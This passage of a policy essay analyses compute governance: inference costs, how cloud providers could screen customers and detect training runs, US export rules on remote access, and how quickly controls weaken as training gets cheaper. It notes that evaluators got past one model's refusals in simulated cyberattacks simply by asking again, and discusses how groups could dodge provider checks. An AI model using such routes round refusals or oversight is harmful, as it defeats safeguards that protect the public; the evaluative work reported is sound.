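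Pressure on providers could still work better against running a model than against training one, because training needs a willing seller only once. A group that runs agents for months needs chips every day, much as the spammers needed their banks, and has to keep paying for them. It loses working time whenever a provider finds and closes one of its accounts.

### Does extra computing make a model more capable?

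Ord argues that a model's parameters are less valuable by themselves if it does better by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and picking the best. If the best results take 100 times as much computing per task, someone with a given number of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A thief who steals the parameters, or a group that downloads them, still has to pay for that computing.

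Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in computing at run time can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. They are largest on long problems that need methodical reasoning and on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Extra computing at run time therefore probably helps a hacker more than someone making a biological weapon, since the hacker can test an attack on a computer, while the weapon maker has to test a protocol in a laboratory.

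*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* makes a reassuring prediction from the same trend: fewer groups will be able to run the best models at full strength. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, makes a related argument about countries in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He compares chips to production lines, since a country with few of them can still make one excellent product but can't make many. He put US computing capacity at about ten times China's, enough to run ten times as many "AI workers". In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he agreed that longer thinking times strengthen the case for export controls.

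These arguments work well for a country that wants AI throughout its economy, but much less well for a small group that wants one result. Ord acknowledges that someone who needs only a few good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, can use a lot of compute on each one, which makes more models good enough for the purpose.

Writing 100,000 tokens with R1 takes 74 seconds on one chip running at 10^14 operations a second. If the group made 10,000 attempts of that length in parallel, it would use about 206 chip-hours, which would cost about $411. Computing would therefore hardly limit the group. Recognising the best of the 10,000 answers would be a bigger obstacle, as would the model reaching its limit long before the last attempt.

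### What more spending bought in 2026

One way to test the argument is to measure how much better agents do with larger budgets. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then ran agents on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, and counted the cost of both the models and their experiments.

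The best agents started well and then levelled off. METR calculated the budget at which each agent's progress only matched what people would have achieved for the same money. This budget ranged from $0 to about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of at most 1.2%. Older models, such as GPT-5, made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest ones, so a better model helped more than a bigger budget.

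The result comes from one problem that people had already worked on for a long time, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments. It also expects that agents will not always level off sooner than people do. A few thousand dollars may buy a small group most of what a given model can do on a problem like this, so a richer rival with the same model gains little from spending more. But the small group also can't make up for a weak model by spending more.

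AI companies behave as though heavy use is worth the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents worked an average of 46 hours a day for each researcher, with several often running at once. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* gave a typical figure of around $600. The increase fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

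At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for 24 hours. If each of the dozen engineers spent that much, the total would rent 600. OpenAI's figure probably represents fewer chips, because list prices have to cover more than the cost of chips.

The agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The extra spending may not have caused the improvement, since the models got better and researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. In a survey of 101 people, though, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest the agents are doing valuable work.

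OpenAI's experience supports Ord and Heim's argument for work such as AI research, where there is always another useful experiment to run. A group with 50 chips would fall far behind a company that gives each researcher the equivalent of 50 chips, but the group could still carry out one attack.

### Compute for experiments

In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost and the agents made up the rest. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also says that automated research in general needs computing both for the agents and for the experiments they propose.

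Experiments take up most of AI companies' research budgets too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Research compute, including training | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

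The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They are also shares of spending, not compute, and experiments usually get fewer FLOP per dollar because chips sit idle between runs.

Serving customers takes another large part of the total. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which appears to include research. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, gives $6.8 billion for all of Anthropic's compute. About 60% therefore went to developing models, and most of the remaining 40% went to running them for customers.

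If followers could copy everything leading companies had learned, they could skip most of the experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, though that figure is somewhat too low. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

If the engineers had to experiment as much as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai did, their planned run of 694,000 chip-hours would be only 12–23% of the total, and they would need their 1,000 chips for four to eight months instead of one. That estimate is probably too high for a group copying a published recipe to reach an old capability, because MiniMax and Z.ai were trying to produce competitive new models.

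Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of successful copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But according to the article, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute at the frontier. The compute savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which may be all a small group wants.

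Experiments are also easier to hide than a final run, because a group can divide them among small providers. METR's agents had continuous access to four H100 servers, and each test run took only a minute or two. But small experiments can be misleading, because some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones.

Agents may increase the advantage of companies that can afford both agents and experiments. According to The Rundown AI, another METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but the study wasn't a controlled experiment.

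### Falling prices and smaller models

The strongest objection to relying on the cost of running models is that this cost is falling quickly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimated in late 2025 that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year, while Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found a five- to tenfold annual fall. If the price fell tenfold a year, the work that cost an OpenAI researcher $2,400 a day in October 2026 would cost $240 a day in October 2027 and $24 a day in October 2028.

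Tasks can be expensive even when tokens are cheap, because agents use so many tokens. Steinberger's $1.3 million bill works out at only $2.16 per million tokens, but each agent cost $13,000 a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the monthly cost per agent at about $3,000 without the faster service he used. A group running its own open-weight model on the 43 H100s estimated earlier would pay about $62,000 for the month, or $620 per agent, though the model would be weaker.

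Smaller models lower the memory requirement as well as the price. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, but it needs less than a twentieth of the memory. The 14-billion-parameter version can fit on an ordinary gaming card if each parameter is stored in half a byte.

Distilled models lose some ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, the 14-billion-parameter distilled version scored 59.1%, and the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the three models scored 97.3%, 93.9% and 83.9%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* expresses doubt that a distilled model could be 100 times smaller than the original and keep the same broad range of abilities. A group with one narrow purpose might not need the full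 range.

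## Can a provider tell which customers to refuse?

Cloud companies can usually tell when a customer is training a very large model, but usually not what the model is for. They also have little chance of picking out one dangerous fine-tuning job among thousands of harmless ones. So a company can control every chip in its data centres and still unknowingly rent some to customers a government wants it to refuse.

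### What a provider sees

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with providers about the records they keep. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider usually have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
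| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer can have done |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the work looks like training |
| Chip measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The same, in more detail |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | What the customer is making |

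Customers can give false personal details, so a name and a payment card are weak evidence of identity. Billing records are much more reliable, because the provider measures the use itself. They also set a ceiling on the size of any training run:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × time

The engineers in the earlier example want 1,000 H100s for 29 days. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the size of the planned run. From the bill alone, the provider can roughly estimate the largest model the engineers could train, but can't tell whether they trained one large model or ten small ones, or just ran an existing model.

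Providers deliberately avoid looking at customers' code and data. Their terms of service generally let them look only with permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law requires it. Companies such as Fireworks, which host the training software as well as the chips, are an exception.

### The proposal to make providers check

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud companies much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules.

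To run these checks, a provider would first list the combinations of chips it offers that could train a leading model in a reasonable time. It would record what training and other kinds of work look like on that equipment, and use these examples to build an automatic classifier. Anyone who wanted to rent equipment on the list would have to prove their identity and declare what they would use it for. The provider would then compare the declaration with its measurements and investigate any mismatch. For a few very large customers, it could also commission a report on who really owns the company, as banks sometimes do.

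Most of this looked practical in 2024. Providers already closed accounts and kept detailed records, and Heim and colleagues thought they could probably also check customers' identities and classify very large jobs. But a provider couldn't check what data a customer had used, or block one particular model, without seeing the customer's code or data.

Confidential computing might eventually help with that. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can certify a fact about a job without revealing anything else. A customer could use it to prove that a training run had left out a certain dataset. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial service when Heim and colleagues wrote. Customers with something to hide would also have little reason to offer proof, so to catch them, a provider would have to demand it from every customer and turn away those who couldn't give it.

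### How well can software recognise training?

Training has a recognisable physical pattern, and several groups have tested how reliably software can detect it. An early classifier reached 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where jobs and equipment vary more. They also noted that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

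Newer results are somewhat better:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Basic readings from groups of up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Power use of a single H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, running a model, and non-AI work |
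| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power use of a whole data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

The method that Rahman and Tajdari tested would be the easiest for a cloud company to adopt. Each second, it takes nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, and it doesn't slow the customer's work or expose any data. The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and found that five seconds of data were almost as good as 30. Kimpson and colleagues instead had in mind an inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's operator and can only put a meter on the building.

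None of these tests involved a real cluster of 1,000 chips with hundreds of customers. Accuracy would probably also be lower for customers with a reason to hide their work, as Heim and colleagues warn.

Even perfect accuracy would not solve the main problem, which is that nearly all training is harmless. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a day, 2,000 of them involve training, and one of those is a group adapting a model for a dangerous purpose. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. At those rates, the provider would flag

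2,000 × 0.989 + 8,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 2,223 jobs.

The list almost certainly includes the dangerous customer, but it also includes more than 2,200 others. Even a flawless classifier would leave 2,000 on the list. To narrow it further, the provider would have to know what each customer was training a model to do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators could lose the ability to reliably distinguish training a model from running it, as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models do more of their reasoning at run time.

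### What size reveals

Size is a better filter when the worry is a very large training run. At the working speed assumed for an H100, a run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of about 60,000. Any provider has very few customers who rent on that scale, so its staff could talk to each of them.

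The engineers' planned run is a hundredth of that threshold. A provider that looked could still find it, because an order for 1,000 connected chips stands out at all but the largest companies. But it would then have to tell the engineers apart from the startups, universities and ordinary businesses that place similar orders.

Fine-tuning uses too little compute for any rule based on size to single it out. A data centre with 10,000 working chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, enough in theory for 80,000 jobs like the engineers' three-hour fine-tuning run. A threshold low enough to include one of these jobs would also include almost every customer who uses the chips.

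### Who rents to newcomers?

Much of the world's rented compute isn't open to new customers. Cloud companies sell some capacity on demand, billed by the second or the hour, to anyone with an account if chips are free. They reserve other capacity in advance for specific customers, for days or months, and the largest AI companies sign contracts that last years.

At the end of 2025, about 15 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million of them, and Chinese companies and the other businesses of Google and Meta probably used about 3 million more. That leaves very roughly 6 million for all other customers. Much of this must be under contract too, but if only 2% were open to newcomers at any moment, that would be 120,000, or 120 times the 1,000 the engineers want. The 2% is a guess, and the chip shortage in 2026 may have pushed the true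 figure well below it. The available chips would also be scattered across many sellers, few of whom would have 1,000 connected chips to spare.

There are at least dozens of those sellers, and the on-demand market may well be less concentrated than chip ownership. As an invented example, suppose four big clouds have 80% of all rentable chips but keep only 5% of theirs for on-demand customers, while small sellers have the other 20% and offer 30% of theirs. For every 100 rentable chips, the big clouds would have 4 on demand and the small sellers would have 6, so the small sellers would supply 60% of the chips a newcomer could get. The on-demand market could instead be more concentrated than ownership if the big clouds keep a lot of spare capacity for short-notice customers.

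Small sellers are probably worse at screening customers. Heim and colleagues expect companies with large AI clusters to have the expertise to build classifiers, but a firm with a few hundred servers may lack it. A small firm with idle chips also loses a larger share of its income when it turns a customer away.

An order for 1,000 connected chips for a month would usually need a reservation, so the customer would probably speak to a salesperson first. That gives the provider a chance to ask questions. A customer who wants one server for an afternoon may never deal with a person.

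### What US law requires

For years, US export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

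In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would also have had to report any deal that they knew of that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the proposal rested on two executive orders, one from the last days of Trump's first term and Biden's order on AI. The department hadn't adopted the proposal when Biden left office, and Trump then revoked Biden's order.

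The proposal would have left large gaps even if the department had adopted it. It did not cover American customers. It would have let the government restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop a foreigner from training a model that might do harm later. A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, is milder still and would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill suggests that no general duty to report is in force, since its sponsors would otherwise have had little reason to write it.

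BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* issued in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models. BIS also advised cloud companies to ask whether a customer planned to take a trained model abroad, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Under an older requirement, exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

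In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model parameters, and restricted rental for the first time. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or an embargoed country such as China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

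"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

counting linked data centres together. That is a far lower threshold than 10^26 FLOP, and the engineers' order would exceed it.

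But the rule would probably not apply to them, because it depends on where a customer's company is based, not on what the customer does. It would cover a Chinese company training a harmless translation model on 1,000 chips, but not a dozen engineers with no ties to an embargoed country. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

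The rule could still help indirectly, because it requires data centres to find out who their customers are. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", which includes checking for indirect ownership. A provider that builds a system to check for Chinese customers could also use it to check for others.

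Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. It had passed the House but not become law by mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Rules elsewhere

European rules on AI mostly cover companies other than compute providers, or problems other than identifying customers. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop and use models, not those who rent out chips. A separate EU rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. About 400 H100s would draw that much, so the reports could help a government find fairly small sites, but not identify their customers. UK regulations from 2018 require cloud companies to manage security risks to their own systems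 and report serious disruptions.

China has stricter rules on identifying customers. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide network access to verify users' real names, and a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work when asked. The Chinese government can therefore probably find out who rents chips from a Chinese cloud more easily than the US government can find out who rents them from an American one, but neither law gives providers a way to recognise a dangerous model.

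### What providers object to

The 2024 proposal drew complaints about cost and lost business because it covered every foreign customer, however small. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president, had criticised the idea in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, critics argued that identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy, and make American clouds less competitive.

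Heim and colleagues respond to the complaint about cost by proposing to check only customers who rent enough compute to train a leading model. There are few of these customers, and each spends tens of millions of dollars or more, so a background check adds little to the bill. This answers the complaint, but it also exempts nearly every small group, including the dozen engineers, who would spend about $1.4 million. To include them, a government would have to check many of the customers the proposal leaves out to keep the scheme affordable.

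On privacy, Heim and colleagues reply that the checks need only billing records and technical measurements, most of which providers already collect. A provider could also keep this information private and report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. This is a reasonable answer for large training runs, but a weaker one for fine-tuning, where the measurements look harmless and the provider would have to inspect the customer's code and data to tell whether the work was harmful.

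Foreign customers also worry that a government could use the checks to spy on them. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand data on more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Europe's top court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with Washington.

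The objection about lost business is the hardest to answer because losing customers could also make the policy less effective. If cloud providers in one country question their customers, those customers can rent in another, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to move. Heim and colleagues therefore want common international standards, modelled on those against money laundering, and consider making access to advanced chips conditional on following them. The November 2026 rule already uses the supply of chips to influence how foreign data centres deal with customers from certain countries. Restricting chip supply this way could hurt American chip companies, and it works only while the United States and its allies make chips that other countries can't replace.

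## Does pressure on providers lose force as models get cheaper?

Pressure on providers loses force because the amount of compute a group needs keeps falling, while the amount it can get elsewhere tends to grow. The pressure will probably stop working within about two years against a group that wants to train its own version of the models that worried developers in 2025. It has already mostly failed against any group that can download such a model.

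### A formula for the time left

Let C be the FLOP needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability, and U the FLOP that one group can gather without any controllable provider. If C falls by a factor a each year and U rises by a factor b, the gap between them shrinks by a × b each year. The group can train the model once the gap closes, which takes

years = ln(C / U) / ln(a × b).

Suppose C is 10^25, U is 10^23, a is 3 and b is 2. The group has a hundredth of what it needs, but the gap shrinks sixfold a year and closes in 2.6 years. If C fell 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would take 4.2 years.

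More realistic inputs mostly give shorter times. A middle estimate of C for late 2026 is 5 × 10^24, and a is probably between 3 and 10. For a group with a fixed budget, b is about 1.4, the long-run yearly growth in computing per dollar. U depends on what the group can find:

| Compute outside controllable providers | U | Years left if C falls threefold a year | Years left if C falls tenfold a year |
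|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s of its own, running for a year | 2 × 10^23 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 rented H100s for a month | 10^24 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 rented H100s for five months | 5 × 10^24 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows roughly show what pressure can achieve. Suppose the engineers in the earlier example can afford only one month on 1,000 chips, and a government persuades the last willing seller to refuse them. If they fall back on 16 chips of their own, they have to wait 13 months longer at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. If they instead have $7 million for five months' rent, they can start as soon as they find a seller.

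The waits depend more on the rate than on C. If C is really ten times higher, they grow by 1.6 years at the slower rate and about 10 months at the faster one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites estimates of the rate from 3- to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the group with 16 chips would wait nine months. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small training runs, it would wait four years.

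Scarce chips also lengthen the wait. If rents kept rising 30% a year, as they did in 2026, a fixed budget would buy less each year and b would be about 0.77. At the slower rate, the group with a month's rent would then wait 1.9 years instead of 1.1.

All these times are for capabilities that leading companies reached in 2025. If a newer capability took 10^27 FLOP, for example, that group would need 2.6 to 4.8 years to reach it.

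### Where the controlled share comes in

The controlled share isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it changes U. For any group, U is the smaller of the amount it can pay for and the amount outside owners will let it have.

At the end of 2025, about 4 million H100-equivalents were beyond the US government's reach. If the controlled share had been 90% instead of 80%, that number would have been about 2 million. The engineers want only 1,000, so their budget could easily still have limited them more than the supply of chips. The higher share would have stopped them only if it had covered the few owners who had 1,000 connected chips free and were willing to deal with strangers.

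Reducing outside capacity would delay a group that could use every chip it found, but only temporarily, because its U would grow with the world's stock of chips. Since 2024 that stock has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so with C falling threefold a year, the gap would shrink 7.5-fold a year. Halving the outside capacity would then delay the group by four months, and raising the controlled share from 80% to 98% would delay it by 14 months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports an older estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. At that rate the gap would shrink 9.9-fold a year, and the delays would be just under four months and 12 months, respectively.

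To hold such a group back permanently, a government would have to shrink the outside capacity as fast as C falls. With C falling threefold a year and the world's stock growing 2.5-fold, the uncontrolled share would have to drop from 20% to 2.7% in one year and to 0.4% in two. If the stock grew 3.3-fold, it would have to drop to 2% and then 0.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), likewise argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion.

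### What the formula leaves out

Besides compute, a group needs suitable training data and engineers who can keep a large training run going, and these may take longer to find than chips. Detection can add to the delay, since a provider or an intelligence agency would have five months to notice a five-month run.

A group that stole a model wouldn't have to wait for training to get cheaper, because it would need no compute for training. According to Barnett, the parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, so a stolen model of that size would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The company it was stolen from couldn't undo the theft, because nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a model is gone.

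An open-weight release has the same effect for everyone at once. It can cut C from 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the amount needed for fine-tuning, which was about 4 × 10^18 FLOP for the engineers' three-hour job. Almost any group has that much compute, so the time left is zero.

Most groups, then, only have to wait until somebody publishes a good enough model. If GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as Epoch AI speculatively estimates, then by the formula a group with 1,000 chips for a month would have had to wait 1.6 to 2.9 years before it could train a model to match it. But Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download, came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI after five months.

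### Who reaches a dangerous capability first?

Cheaper training also helps the largest developers, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out. They define compute efficiency as the performance that a developer gets for each dollar of training compute:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

Here f_h converts money into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Both improve over time. Together, for example, they cut the cost of training a model to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

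When efficiency rises, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a new capability would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, and three developers can train models with up to 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. If the required compute falls tenfold a year and each developer's compute stays the same, the largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the second after three and the smallest after five. After three years, the largest can train models that would have taken 10^29 FLOP at the start. It is still well ahead, but the second developer now has the original capability too.

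The largest developers also keep increasing their budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest developer in the example would reach the capability after seven months instead of a year. The other two would take as long as before, so governments would have 29 months' warning instead of 24 before the second developer caught up.

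Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually encounter new dangers first, so governments can learn about them by overseeing a few companies. They expect this oversight to address the worst risks only temporarily, because smaller developers will later encounter the same dangers.

They also discuss exceptions, such as specialised biological models. AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Leaders can also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute barely improved it after that.

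### Did 2025 and 2026 follow that pattern?

Recent releases mostly fit a pattern in which other developers match a leading model within months, while the leaders release better ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Three months later, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 got the same score with an eighth of the compute. In April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152, just above the 150 of GPT-5, which was released the previous August. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, and it scored 158.

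Large developers were also the first to face the new dangers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking skills too risky for general release, so it let only a few major technology companies use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing (*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS).

Some researchers doubted that Mythos was so far ahead. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, gave eight other models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it, including some small open models. But the test left out much of the work, which is finding the relevant code in a large program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes a better reason for doubt: GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after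 Mythos Preview and matched it on a range of cyber tests. That still fits the account by Pilz and colleagues, because OpenAI is also a very large developer, but it means that Anthropic's lead was short.

The lead over open-weight models is longer but seems to be shrinking. AISI put the delay for cyberattacks at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in mid-2026. It warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

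The followers' models are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Pilz and colleagues' account is less accurate about how capabilities reach the smallest groups. In the example with three developers, the smallest got a capability two years after the second. In practice, the second developer has often published its model, and the smallest group has had it the same day. Pilz and colleagues foresaw this but treated it as an exception, and by 2026 it had become the usual way for the smallest groups to get new capabilities.

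### Using the time to build defences

Even if a dangerous capability will eventually spread, a government can use the time before then to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can see that leading models will soon have the capability, and ends when the capability is widely available.

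Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The first kind can focus on the few companies with enormous data centres, for example to learn how close the best models are to a new danger. Stopping terrorists from getting help with smallpox is the second kind, because it means controlling a fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

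Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to build defences. They could help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from the development of a capability, through its spread and use, to the first damage and the wider consequences. Pressure on providers acts on the first two stages. Adaptation acts later, by making misuse harder, stopping an attempt from succeeding, or limiting the consequences if it succeeds. Against an attack on a power grid, for example, operators could detect intruders earlier, use AI to defend their networks, and keep spare equipment and repair plans ready. These defences would work even if the attacker had rented chips from a country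 that refused to cooperate.

But the buffer may be too short. Toner wrote in 2025 that something that needed a world-class cluster could often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated this lag at 6 to 12 months. Toner accepts that defences could take longer to build than the buffer allows, and that a new technique could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defences against them.

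These objections are stronger for some threats than for others. A software company can fix a known flaw within months, but developing a new vaccine or building a reserve of medical equipment can take years. Governments can start before a model is finished, though. OpenAI had already warned in its safety report on the research tool Deep Research that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had begun, so governments had had warning since at least 2025.

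Pressure on providers can lengthen the buffer for a group that has to train its own model, by about 7 to 13 months in the engineers' case, but not for a group that is waiting to download an open-weight model. Delaying the release of open-weight models would help against both groups.

### Lowering the limits every year

Another response is to keep the controls and tighten them as efficiency improves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower a legal limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed version:

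| Rule in the draft treaty | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | above 10^22 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models, prohibited | above 10^23 FLOP |
| All other training, prohibited | above 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips allowed outside monitored sites | up to 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster |

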